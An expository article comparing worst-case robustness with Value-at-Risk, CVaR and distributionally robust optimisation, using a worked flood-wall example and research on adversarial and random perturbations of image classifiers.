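# Worst-case robustness compared with Value-at-Risk, Conditional Value-at-Risk and distributionally robust optimisation

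## What each measure of robustness says

A decision, design or trained model is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those its makers planned for. Structural engineers want robust bridges, banks want robust portfolios, and machine-learning researchers want image classifiers that still recognise a photograph after someone has altered some of its pixels. Researchers in these fields have defined robustness precisely in several conflicting ways. Worst-case robustness means that no change within a stated set does serious harm, however improbable the change. Probabilistic measures allow harmful changes if they are rare or the harm stays small on average, so using these measures requires knowing or estimating a probability distribution.

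The best-known probabilistic measures come from finance and operations research. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a level that the loss stays at or below with a chosen probability. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guards against a family of distributions instead of assuming a single one. A claim that a system is robust can be based on any of these measures, and the same system can look safe by one and ruinous by another.

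### One decision and its possible losses

Suppose a town must choose the height of a flood wall, and call this decision θ. A perturbation δ is a change to the situation the decision faces, here whatever the river does next year. The perturbation set Δ contains every perturbation that counts as possible. The loss ℓ(θ, δ) measures how bad the outcome is, with larger numbers worse; for the town, it is the year's cost in millions of euros. The same notation works for a bank, where θ is a portfolio and δ is a movement in prices. For an image classifier, θ is the trained parameters, δ is a change to the pixels, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

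Probability first enters with the reference distribution P, which assigns probabilities to the perturbations in Δ. Suppose the town's engineers estimate the following (invented) figures for one wall height: a quiet year has probability 0.90 and costs 1, high water has probability 0.08 and costs 5, a serious flood has probability 0.015 and costs 20, and a breach has probability 0.005 and costs 100.

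### Six ways to reduce the losses to one number

The expected loss weights each loss by its probability:

E_P[ℓ(θ, δ)] = 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.015 × 20 + 0.005 × 100 = 2.1

VaR needs a level α. At α = 0.95 the worst 5% of outcomes form the tail, so the tolerated fraction is ρ = 1 − α = 0.05. VaR is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR_α(θ) = min { t : P(ℓ(θ, δ) ≤ t) ≥ α }

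The town's loss is at most 1 with probability 0.90, which is below 0.95, and at most 5 with probability 0.98, which is above it, so VaR at 0.95 is 5. This does not measure how bad losses might be in the remaining 2% of years. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a very serious shortcoming of a measure that regulators had already written into industry rules.

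CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of outcomes. Here the worst 5% takes in all the breaches (0.5%), all the serious floods (1.5%) and then 3 of the 8 percentage points of high water. In symbols:

CVaR_α(θ) = (1/ρ) × { [P(ℓ ≤ VaR_α) − α] × VaR_α + the sum of probability × loss over all losses above VaR_α }

For the town this is (0.03 × 5 + 0.015 × 20 + 0.005 × 100) / 0.05 = 19.

The first term is needed because the 5% boundary falls in the middle of an outcome. Two simpler averages avoid splitting that outcome, but neither equals CVaR here: averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 40, and averaging all losses at or above VaR gives 12. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR lies between these two averages, and that all three coincide when the distribution has no jump at VaR. With a finite list of scenarios there is always a jump. Writers have used "mean shortfall"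 for the quantity that is 40 here and "tail VaR" for the one that is 12, while "expected shortfall" has had more than one meaning, so anyone checking a reported figure needs its formula as well as its name.

The fourth measure drops the assumption that P is exactly right. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define an ambiguity set as a family of distributions consistent with whatever the decision-maker does know. Call it 𝒬. The worst-case expected loss is the largest expected loss that any member produces, and DRO is the choice of the decision that makes this as small as possible:

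min over θ of sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ, δ)]

Suppose the engineers believe that their probabilities could be too low, but by no more than a factor of two, so the density ratio between the true distribution and P is at most 2. The least favourable distribution then doubles the probability of a breach to 0.01, a serious flood to 0.03 and high water to 0.16, which leaves 0.80 for quiet years. The expected loss under it is 3.2. With a factor of 20 instead of 2, the expected loss is 19, the same as the CVaR, because the CVaR at the 95% level is the largest expected loss over all distributions whose density ratio to P is at most 20. The measure equals the ordinary expected loss if 𝒬 contains only P, and the worst case if 𝒬 contains every distribution on Δ, because one such distribution puts all its probability on the most damaging perturbation.

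The essential supremum is the largest loss once perturbations of total probability zero drop out, or min { t : P(ℓ(θ, δ) ≤ t) = 1 }. The supremum is the least number that no loss in Δ exceeds:

sup over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ, δ)

It is the measure behind worst-case, or adversarial, robustness. P does not appear in the formula. For the town both quantities are 100.

### Two changes to the example

If a breach causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, with the same probability, CVaR rises to 1,009. VaR stays at 5 because the loss is still at or below 5 with probability 0.98.

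A separate change to the original figures adds the possibility that someone opens the sluice gates on purpose, causing a loss of 1,000. This can happen, so it belongs in Δ, but the flood records contain no instance of it and its probability under P is zero. Every measure computed from P alone therefore keeps its value, and only the supremum changes.

| Measure | Original losses | Breach costs 10,000 | Sluice gates added, probability zero |
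|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2.1 | 51.6 | 2.1 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 19 | 1,009 | 19 |
| Worst-case expected loss, probabilities at most doubled | 3.2 | 102.2 | 3.2 |
| Essential supremum | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Supremum | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Some of the ordering in the table holds in general. Neither the expected loss nor VaR ever exceeds CVaR, CVaR never exceeds the essential supremum, and the essential supremum never exceeds the supremum. VaR can be above or below the expected loss. With the costlier breach, the expected loss is 51.6 a year but VaR is still 5, so a town that budgeted for its VaR would set aside less than its average annual loss.

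The worst-case expected loss doesn't change in the last column only because the engineers chose an ambiguity set that can at most double each probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero. An ambiguity set could instead be based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Such a set can allow some probability to move onto the sluice gates, which would raise the worst-case expected loss.

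The last two rows can differ because an event with probability zero can still happen. If water levels vary continuously, each exact level has probability zero, yet the river reaches one of them. A loss that spikes at one exact level hardly matters when the level is random, since that level will almost surely not occur, but it can matter a great deal when an adversary chooses the level. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the essential supremum as a weaker adversary than the supremum, though it also cites a proof that the two training problems can have the same optimal value for rich enough classes of models.

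Robey and colleagues use VaR under the name "ρ-essential supremum", the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. This is VaR at level 1 − ρ. In classification, the quantity of interest is often probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model's output stays correct when the perturbation comes from P. If a classifier gives a wrong label for 2% of the perturbations around an image, its probabilistic robustness there is 0.98 and its expected loss is 0.02. At the 0.95 level, its VaR is 0, because 2% is within the tolerated 5%, and its CVaR is 0.4, because wrong labels make up two fifths of the worst 5%. The supremum is 1. The classifier can therefore be called robust at that image under VaR but not under the supremum, even though both are calculated from the same errors.

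### The measure also changes the decision

So far θ has been fixed. In practice, people choose θ to minimise one of these measures, and different measures lead to different choices. In *What is a robust decision?*, Pflug (2014) applies most of the methods to one production problem. A firm makes two goods with limited shared capacity and must set quantities before it knows demand, which is normally distributed for each good. Maximising expected profit gives 147 units of the first good and 102 of the second. Optimising CVaR, which Pflug calls average value-at-risk and applies to the low end of profits, gives 109 and 127. A DRO version gives 105 and 130 with the larger of two ambiguity radii, where the radius is how far the ambiguity set extends from the reference distribution. The most cautious plan, 84 and 132, comes from a method that chooses a region holding 90% of the probability and prepares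 for the worst demand inside it.

Pflug calls that last plan "the wrong solution" because the firm required only that the chance of overproducing either good be at most 10%. A plan that avoids overproduction everywhere in a fixed 90% region meets this requirement, but so do many other plans whose failures fall in a different 10%. When the excluded 10% can depend on the plan, the answer changes to 117 and 122. Protecting against every outcome in a set fixed in advance is therefore a stricter requirement than limiting the probability of failure to 10%, even when the set holds exactly 90% of the probability.

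### Where the measures came from

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty before any of these formulas existed. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, as in insurance. Under uncertainty, they cannot form such a group because the situation is nearly unique. Knight thought the two so different that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". But he conceded that a person facing one isolated case behaves much the same way under both, turning an opinion into something like a probability and acting on it. An engineer using VaR or CVaR can likewise write down a probability distribution P even when no measurement supports it.

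Abraham Wald provided a decision rule for cases without probabilities. According to *Abraham Wald*, a biography in the MacTutor online archive of the history of mathematics, his 1939 paper introduced loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules as parts of a general theory of statistical decisions. A risk function gives a rule's expected loss for each possible true state of the world, and the minimax rule minimises the largest of these losses. In 1950 Wald wrote that a minimax solution seems, in general, reasonable when a prior distribution over the states does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter.

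Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) repeat that remark in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which gives the rule a foundation in preferences. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Many people are indifferent between the colours within each urn but would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can account for this. Preferring to bet on black from A rather than from B implies that black has a probability below one half in B. The same preference for red implies that red also has a probability below one half in B, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

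Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the choice by assuming that the person has a set of probabilities for urn B and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over that set. If the chance of black could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, either bet on urn B is worth $30 at worst (taking utility as proportional to money), against $50 for urn A. They proved that a person chooses in this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions, including an aversion to uncertainty. Replacing utility with its negative, loss, turns this rule into the objective of DRO. The theorem shows that the rule is a consistent way to choose, but it doesn't determine which distributions belong in the set.

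Operations researchers had reached the same objective earlier, for practical reasons. In RAND's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, Herbert Scarf studied how much of an item to buy before demand is known. Kuhn and colleagues report that in his 1958 treatment the buyer knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order quantity that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed replacing the distribution with a set of possible parameter values. This requires less computation and less information, but it treats every value in the set alike. Kuhn and colleagues cite the resulting conservatism as one reason researchers turned to DRO as a middle course.

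In finance, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed the axioms of coherence in 1999 as conditions that a sensible measure of risk should satisfy. The risk of two losses together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks, and doubling a loss should double its risk. A certain loss of c should have risk c. A loss that is never larger than another should not have a higher risk. VaR fails the first axiom, since two positions can each have a VaR of zero but a positive VaR when held together. CVaR satisfies all four. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 paper, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had shown how to minimise CVaR, but only for continuous losses. Their 2002 paper extended the definition to distributions with jumps, like the town's, and proved coherence there. Artzner and his co-authors, with later work by Delbaen, also linked the two traditions by showing that, under a technical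 continuity condition, every coherent measure is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions.

Machine learning researchers turned to the worst case after a failure reported in 2013 by two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy. Models with good average accuracy could change their answer when their input was altered too slightly for a person to notice. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. The main response was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the most damaging perturbations that a search can find, so that it approximately minimises a supremum. Robey and colleagues object that this sacrifices accuracy on unaltered data for the sake of a few rare perturbations, and they propose tolerating errors on a fraction ρ of perturbations. Their argument needs a distribution over Δ, and they suggest the uniform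 one as an example. It is easy to sample from, but it measures only how much of Δ a group of perturbations fills, and nobody has estimated it from how attackers behave.

### What can happen, and how often

A perturbation set specifies what can happen, and a distribution also specifies how often. Errors in these two kinds of information have different effects. If the town's engineers had underestimated the probability of a breach by a factor of ten, so that its true value was 0.05 and that of a quiet year was 0.855, the expected loss would be about 6.6 instead of 2.1, VaR would be 20 instead of 5, and CVaR would be 100 instead of 19. The figure of 3.2, which allows for doubled probabilities, would not have covered the error. The supremum would still be 100, because Δ had not changed. But if the engineers had left the sluice gates out of Δ, the supremum would also be wrong by a factor of ten,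 and better estimates of how often ordinary floods occur would not have corrected it.

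## Deciding whether perturbations are drawn at random or chosen

In the flood-wall example, the river rises and falls regardless of where the wall is weakest, so past water levels are a fair guide to how often it will cause a breach. If a breach has an annual probability of 0.005 under P, the town can expect the river to cause one about every 200 years. That figure doesn't apply to a saboteur who wants the town to flood, because the saboteur looks for the weakest point and can choose the rare event on the first attempt. Four questions about the source of the perturbations, asked in order, settle most choices between the supremum and the measures that rely on P.

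### Questions about the source

Whether to treat perturbations as random or chosen depends on whether anyone gains from the model's failure. Nobody produces sensor noise, changes in lighting or transmission faults to make a model fail. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe worst-case robustness as right for security but too pessimistic for random perturbations like these. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) suggest in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* that worst-case settings may also be less representative of real medical applications. But the field of application alone does not determine which kind of perturbation to expect. Electronic noise in a scanner is random, but someone who bills for treatment might gain from a scan that a model wrongly labels as diseased.

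The person who gains need not intend any harm. Suppose a company offers to buy houses at prices from a formula whose errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €20,000. Owners know their houses better than the company does and accept only offers above the true value. The company then overpays for every house it buys, by about €16,000 on average, because the owners select the errors that favour them.

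If someone does gain, the next step is to establish what they can observe. An attacker with a copy of the model can repeatedly calculate and make the small change to an input that raises the loss fastest, so the appropriate measure is the supremum over Δ. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt worked has to use trial and error. Someone who can alter only a few features of the input, or who understands only part of the system, is somewhere between these two.

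The number of tries matters most for attackers who know little. Consider a crude attacker who has no plan and simply submits random perturbations. If each one causes a failure with probability p, independently of the rest, then all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A tolerated fraction of 5% allows p = 0.05, which gives an attacker a slightly better than even chance of success in 14 tries and a 95% chance in 59. The designer must reduce p to about 10^-8 to limit an attacker who makes a million tries to a 1% chance of success. The probabilistic measures still apply to this attacker, but the tolerated fraction has to shrink roughly in proportion as the number of tries grows. A product with a million users can face a million tries even if each user makes only one.

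The last question is whether the source reacts to the decision. It can do so without anyone intending it. For example, a flood wall narrows the river, which can raise the water level, so the town needs the distribution of levels with the wall in place. If the town knows how P depends on θ, it can still use VaR or CVaR. Fraudsters, however, deliberately study a bank's new filter and switch to frauds it misses, so last year's frauds are a poor sample of next year's. If they can keep adapting over many rounds, the bank also needs a limit on what they can do in total.

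| Source of the perturbations | What to control |
|---|---|
| Nobody gains from failure, and the source does not react | VaR, CVaR or the failure probability p under P |
| Nobody gains, but the decision changes the source | The same measures, under a distribution that depends on θ |
| An attacker makes n blind tries | 1 − (1 − p)^n |
| An attacker can search part of Δ | The largest loss over that part |
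| An attacker knows the system and can search all of Δ | The supremum over Δ |

### "Almost every" and "every" in high dimension

An attacker who can only draw perturbations at random is nearly harmless if p, the probability that a draw causes damage, is small enough. But a tiny p is no evidence that damaging perturbations are far from the original input, and the difference between random and chosen perturbations grows with the number of dimensions.

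A linear classifier is the simplest case. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and assigns a label depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The image's margin is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. If the margin is 1, a perturbation of length 1 aimed straight at the boundary reaches it.

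Now replace the aimed perturbation with random noise of length 5. Only the component of the noise that points at the boundary counts, and it has to be at least 1. The squares of the 3,072 components add up to 25. Since no direction is special, each component has a mean square of 25/3,072 and a typical size of 5/√3,072, or about 0.09. Crossing the boundary takes a component 11 times as large. Each component is very nearly normally distributed, and a normal variable exceeds 11.09 standard deviations with probability 7 × 10^-29, which is near 10^-28. (This is for Gaussian noise with a typical length of 5. If the length is exactly 5 every time, the probability is 2 × 10^-29.)

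An attacker who tries a billion random perturbations a second would need hundreds of billions of years to hit an event of probability 10^-28. An attacker who knows the weights needs only one try, because they can compute the direction of the perturbation from the weights, and singling out an event that rare takes only about 93 bits of information.

The same steps work for any margin a, noise length r and dimension d. The component towards the boundary has standard deviation r/√d, so

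P(noise crosses the boundary) ≈ Φ(−a√d / r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting this equal to p and solving for r gives the noise length at which a fraction p of random perturbations cross:

r ≈ a√d / Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

A chosen perturbation needs only length a, so random noise has to be √d / Φ⁻¹(1 − p) times as long. For p = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions, this ratio is 55.4/2.33, or about 24.

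*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bounds how much more random noise than adversarial noise a linear classifier can tolerate. It compares the longest random perturbation that changes the label at most a given fraction of the time with the shortest perturbation that changes it at all, averaging both over the data. When that fraction is 1%, the random perturbation is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as long as the adversarial one, where d is the number of input dimensions. In 2,500 dimensions, it is therefore at least 15 times as long. In tests on handwritten fours and fives, a fairly accurate linear classifier changed its answer after adversarial perturbations about a tenth as long as the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of the other. Polynomial classifiers, which the theorem does not cover, also tolerated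 more random noise than adversarial noise.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d result to deep networks, whose boundaries are curved. The result holds if the boundary bends little over the distance the noise covers, and their estimates closely fitted several image networks. They also studied an attacker who can search only k random directions out of d and therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest one. With 1% of the directions the factor is 10, compared with about 55 for a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions. An attacker with even slight knowledge of a system can therefore get much closer to the worst case than random noise does.

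Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate in noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate and error rate p, a linear classifier's nearest error is at distance σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p). They measured the error rate and the distance for networks trained on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most images lay close to the linear prediction. For one ImageNet picture, 0.1% of random perturbations with a typical length of 31 produced a particular wrong label. The linear formula puts the nearest such error at distance 0.25, and a search found one at 0.19.

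According to Ford and colleagues, errors in noise and adversarial errors belong to the same regions of the input space, and any measurable error rate in noise is a sign of damaging perturbations close by. A theorem about Gaussian distributions supports this for boundaries of any shape. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the error rate p is below one half, at least half of all noisy images lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When σ = 0.1, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error can be at least 0.5 only if the error rate is no more than about 3 in 10 million.

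It is still unclear how much of the weakness of image classifiers comes from geometry alone. Several theorems imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimension if each class spreads its probability widely enough through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that real image classes don't meet this condition, since the volume they occupy shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, but that attacks became easier anyway. For the most robust model at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, this fell by a factor of about 6 on one image collection and more than 20 on another. The total length of the perturbation still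 grew, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels.

### What tolerating a few failures saves

The same geometry that makes random noise unlikely to produce a damaging perturbation also lets a classifier guard against nearly all perturbations with little loss of accuracy. Robey and colleagues solve one case exactly, in which two classes of points have Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction, centred at μ and −μ. The perturbation set Δ is a ball of radius ε, smaller than the length of μ, and P is uniform over the ball. A classifier fails at a point if more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations there lead to a wrong label.

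With a linear classifier, a point passes this test if it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least a distance s away, where s is how far from the ball's centre a flat cut removes a fraction ρ of the volume. At ρ = 0 the cut can remove nothing, so s = ε. For ρ above zero, the calculation for random noise gives

s ≈ ε × Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

which shrinks to zero as d grows. The robustness requirement has the same effect on the error rate as moving each class a distance s closer to the other. Robey and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 compares the lowest robust error rate that a linear classifier can reach with the lowest error rate on unaltered points. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, or faster, for any fixed ρ above zero and up to one half. At ρ = 0 it does not shrink.

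Suppose, for illustration, that the classes are equally common, μ has length 2 and ε is 1. The error rate on unaltered points is then 2.3%, and the lowest robust error rates are as follows.

| Tolerated fraction ρ | 100 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 10^-6 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| 10^-28 | 12% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

In 3,072 dimensions, even a tolerance of ρ = 10^-28 removes most of the penalty that appears at ρ = 0. In 100 dimensions, the same tolerance removes much less, so the result requires ρ to stay fixed as the dimension grows.

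The increase in the proposition can occur without any loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. When the classes are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between them in every row of the table, so ordinary accuracy stays at 97.7%. The increase comes entirely from points near the boundary that fail the stricter test. When one class is more common, the best boundary does move, and ordinary accuracy falls.

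The radius also has to stay fixed as d grows. Researchers often limit the change to each pixel instead, which lets the length of a perturbation grow in proportion to √d and cancels the √d in the formula for s. Real classes are not Gaussian and deep networks are not linear, so the proposition shows that the loss of accuracy can vanish but doesn't predict its size for a particular network. It also assumes that perturbations are uniform over the ball, so they don't tend to point towards the decision boundary.

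### Noise that leans towards the attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, studied a family of distributions that ranges from isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction, to noise aligned with an attack. The method adds κu to Gaussian noise, where u is a direction that an attack has found, and rescales the sum to the length of the original attack. The noise is isotropic at κ = 0 and concentrates around u as κ increases. Rossolini proposes the fourth root of the dimension as a reference value for κ, at which the noise still behaves much like isotropic noise. This is about 7 for CIFAR-10 images and 19 for the larger ImageNet images.

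For the linear classifier with margin 1, the probability that noise from this family crosses the boundary depends heavily on whether the noise is isotropic. Noise of length exactly 5 crosses with probability 2 × 10^-29 at κ = 0, where it is isotropic, about 1 in 15,000 at κ = 7.4, and one half at κ = 11.3. Even at κ = 11.3, the noise's component towards the boundary is only about a fifth of its length. An engineer who assumed isotropic noise when the true value was κ = 7.4 would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of more than 10^24.

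Rossolini compared several attacks on real networks, using 2,000 ImageNet images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that increase the loss, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Rossolini's own directional noisy attack averages over noisy versions of the current perturbation to find broad regions of failure. The results below are for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255 of its full range.

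| Attack | Success rate of the attack itself | Average error rate at the reference κ | κ needed for a 25% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD had the highest success rate but found the narrowest failures, so anyone who ranked these attacks by success rate alone would misjudge their relevance to random noise.

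Rossolini also simulated the crude attacker, trying up to 700,000 uniformly random perturbations per image and counting a failure if any of them changed the label. The random search changed the labels of far fewer images than the attacks did, except when the perturbations were large. By the formula for n tries, 700,000 attempts have an even chance of finding a failure of probability 10^-6, so images whose labels changed under the attacks but not under the random search probably had failure probabilities of about 10^-6 or less.

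The network's confidence indicated which images would have a high error rate only when the noise was close to isotropic. At κ = 5, most of the images with a high error rate were ones the network had classified with low confidence before noise was added. At κ = 50, many had been classified with high confidence. A system that refers uncertain cases to a person may therefore catch many failures from random noise but miss the ones an attacker selects.

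Rossolini concludes that the failures these attacks exploit have limited relevance under realistic perturbation distributions. The experiments support this for nearly isotropic noise, but they do not show that fog, blur or a faulty sensor produces such noise, because Rossolini did not fit κ to measurements of any of them.

### The dispute over conservatism

Some researchers use the worst case even where no attacker exists, because it doesn't require them to specify a probability distribution, which they could get wrong. *Robust Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2016) uses it to choose whom to approach first in a social network so that a behaviour spreads as far as possible. Several models of how influence spreads may fit the data, and the paper looks for a choice that does well under all of them, relative to the best possible choice for each. Assigning probabilities to the models would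 mean estimating them from the same sparse and noisy data that left the right model uncertain, and a wrong estimate could lead to a very poor choice.

They also explain why adding random noise to a model may not capture uncertainty at all. Suppose the chance that one person influences another is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, independently for each pair. The expected spread is then the same as with a fixed chance of 0.2. Only errors that affect many pairs together change the expected spread, and a distribution of correlated errors is harder to learn.

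Worst-case robustness is measured over a set of allowed perturbations, and the same network can look fragile or fairly sound depending on which perturbations the set includes. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on an artificial visual task with known correct answers. When they allowed only perturbed images that the task itself could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between classes.

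Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, face the same choice in medicine. Their method picks the treatment with the best outcome under the least favourable variation in a measurement such as a cholesterol reading. They treat the adversary as a technical way to obtain a guarantee and don't assume anyone is manipulating the reading. The user sets the radius of allowed variation. Harikumar and colleagues prove that a larger radius can never improve the worst-case outcome, and they warn that too small a radius makes decisions look safer than they are.

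Dependence on Δ is a weaker objection to worst-case robustness when the alternative is a uniform distribution over Δ, because the failure probability then depends on Δ too. Doubling the volume of Δ by adding harmless perturbations halves the measured failure probability, even though the classifier has not changed. The worst-case loss cannot fall when Δ grows, so a designer who is unsure how large Δ should be can at least err on the safe side by choosing a larger set.

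Wang and colleagues accept that earlier probabilistic methods assume a known distribution, which is rarely realistic. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes learning a perturbation distribution instead of fixing one, to estimate risk conservatively. In its experiments, the learned distribution shifted probability from the unperturbed input towards the edges, where classifiers are more likely to fail. This makes the estimate more cautious and less like a forecast of naturally occurring perturbations.

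A bound on the supremum holds however a capable attacker searches, and no choice of P gives the same guarantee. A network that Robey and colleagues trained for probabilistic robustness had 94% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but less than 1% under a PGD attack. Few real attackers have full access to a model, which an evaluation can account for by restricting Δ to what the attacker can reach or by counting the attacker's tries.

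Robey and colleagues' complaint that worst-case methods give up too much for the sake of rare events is strongest when perturbations are random. A town that raised its wall to stop a flood of probability 10^-28 would waste money that could prevent more likely harm. If someone can choose the perturbation, however, its rarity under P is no reason to ignore it. Experiments by He and Kempe suggest that the choice of method sometimes makes little practical difference anyway. Their algorithm designed for robustness usually did better by the worst-case standard than simple alternatives, but often by a narrow margin.

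Besides losing accuracy, robust classifiers often take significantly longer to train, as Bungert and colleagues (2026) note. Worst-case protection can also require more data. Robey and colleagues construct classes of models for which learning at ρ = 0 needs many more examples than learning at a positive ρ, though these classes are specially constructed and may have little bearing on ordinary networks.

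Adversarial training also gives some protection against random noise. Ford and colleagues found that it increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of Gaussian noise a network could tolerate. Training on Gaussian noise also increased both, but it improved noise tolerance more and distance to the nearest error less. A developer who has established that nobody gains from the network's failure, and that the disturbances resemble Gaussian noise, can therefore get more of the protection they need from training on Gaussian noise, which is the simpler method.

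## Using Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk: which tail losses count

If nobody gains from a failure and P describes how often each perturbation occurs, a designer can use either VaR or CVaR. The choice depends mainly on whether the size of the rare losses matters.

### VaR as a game

VaR is the result of a game with two moves. After choosing θ, the decision-maker strikes out any set S of perturbations whose total probability is at most ρ. An adversary then picks the most damaging perturbation that remains:

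VaR_α(θ) = min over S with P(S) ≤ ρ of { sup over δ outside S of ℓ(θ, δ) }

With ρ = 0.05, the town can strike out perturbations with a total probability of 5%. It strikes out breaches and serious floods, which together have probability 2%. It cannot also strike out high water, which has probability 8%, so the adversary picks high water and the loss is 5. With ρ = 0.10, the town could strike out high water as well, and VaR would be 1. The town can always strike out perturbations of probability zero, so the sluice gates never affect VaR. At ρ = 0 it can strike out nothing else, and VaR equals the essential supremum of the loss.

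The town always does best by striking out its largest losses, however large they are, so anyone minimising VaR has a reason to shift losses into the outcomes that are struck out. Suppose a redesigned wall reduces the cost of high water from 5 to 4 but raises the cost of a breach from 100 to 10,000. VaR falls from 5 to 4, while the expected loss rises from 2.1 to 51.5.

### CVaR as a limited adversary

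In the corresponding game for CVaR, the adversary changes the probabilities instead of picking a perturbation. The new distribution Q may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/(1 − α), which is 1/ρ:

CVaR_α(θ) = max over Q with density ratio to P at most 1/(1 − α) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, δ)]

At α = 0.95, the cap is 20. The adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome to its cap, then that of the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1.

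| Outcome | Loss | Probability under P | Most that the cap allows | Probability under Q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 100 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Serious flood | 20 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6 |
| High water | 5 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Quiet year | 1 | 0.90 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 19, which matches the CVaR from the original definition. No other distribution within the cap gives a higher expected loss, by an argument adapted from *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015). Let w* be the density ratio of the distribution in the table, w the ratio of any other distribution within the cap, and v the VaR. Where the loss exceeds v, w* is at the cap, so w* − w is at least zero. Where the loss is below v, w* is zero, so w* − w is at most zero. The product (ℓ − v)(w* − w) is therefore never negative,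 and neither is its average under P. Both ratios average 1 under P, so the terms in v cancel and leave E_P[ℓw*] ≥ E_P[ℓw].

Embrechts and Wang connect this form to stress testing. For continuous losses, CVaR is the largest average loss over any event with probability at least ρ, so when ρ is 5%, a tester can look for the most damaging set of scenarios whose combined probability is at least 5%. When there are only a few possible outcomes, the tester must be able to count part of an outcome's probability, as the town's CVaR does with high water.

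As α falls to 0, the cap falls to 1, Q has to equal P, and CVaR becomes the expected loss of 2.1. As α approaches 1, the cap grows without limit and CVaR approaches the essential supremum. For the town, CVaR reaches that limit at α = 0.995, where the cap is 200, which is enough to raise the probability of a breach from 0.005 to 1. CVaR is therefore 100 at every level from 0.995 upwards, and it doesn't include the sluice gates at any level.

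The cap also prevents the adversary from considering some less obvious errors in P. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, point out that if a distribution has a heavier tail than P, its density ratio to P grows without limit and exceeds any finite cap. Suppose losses are exponential with mean 1 under P, but their true mean is 2. The density ratio exceeds 20, the cap at level 0.95, once the loss exceeds 7.4, so the adversary cannot choose the true distribution. The 0.95 CVaR under P is 4.0, which still covers the true expected loss of 2 but is only half the true CVaR of 8.0.

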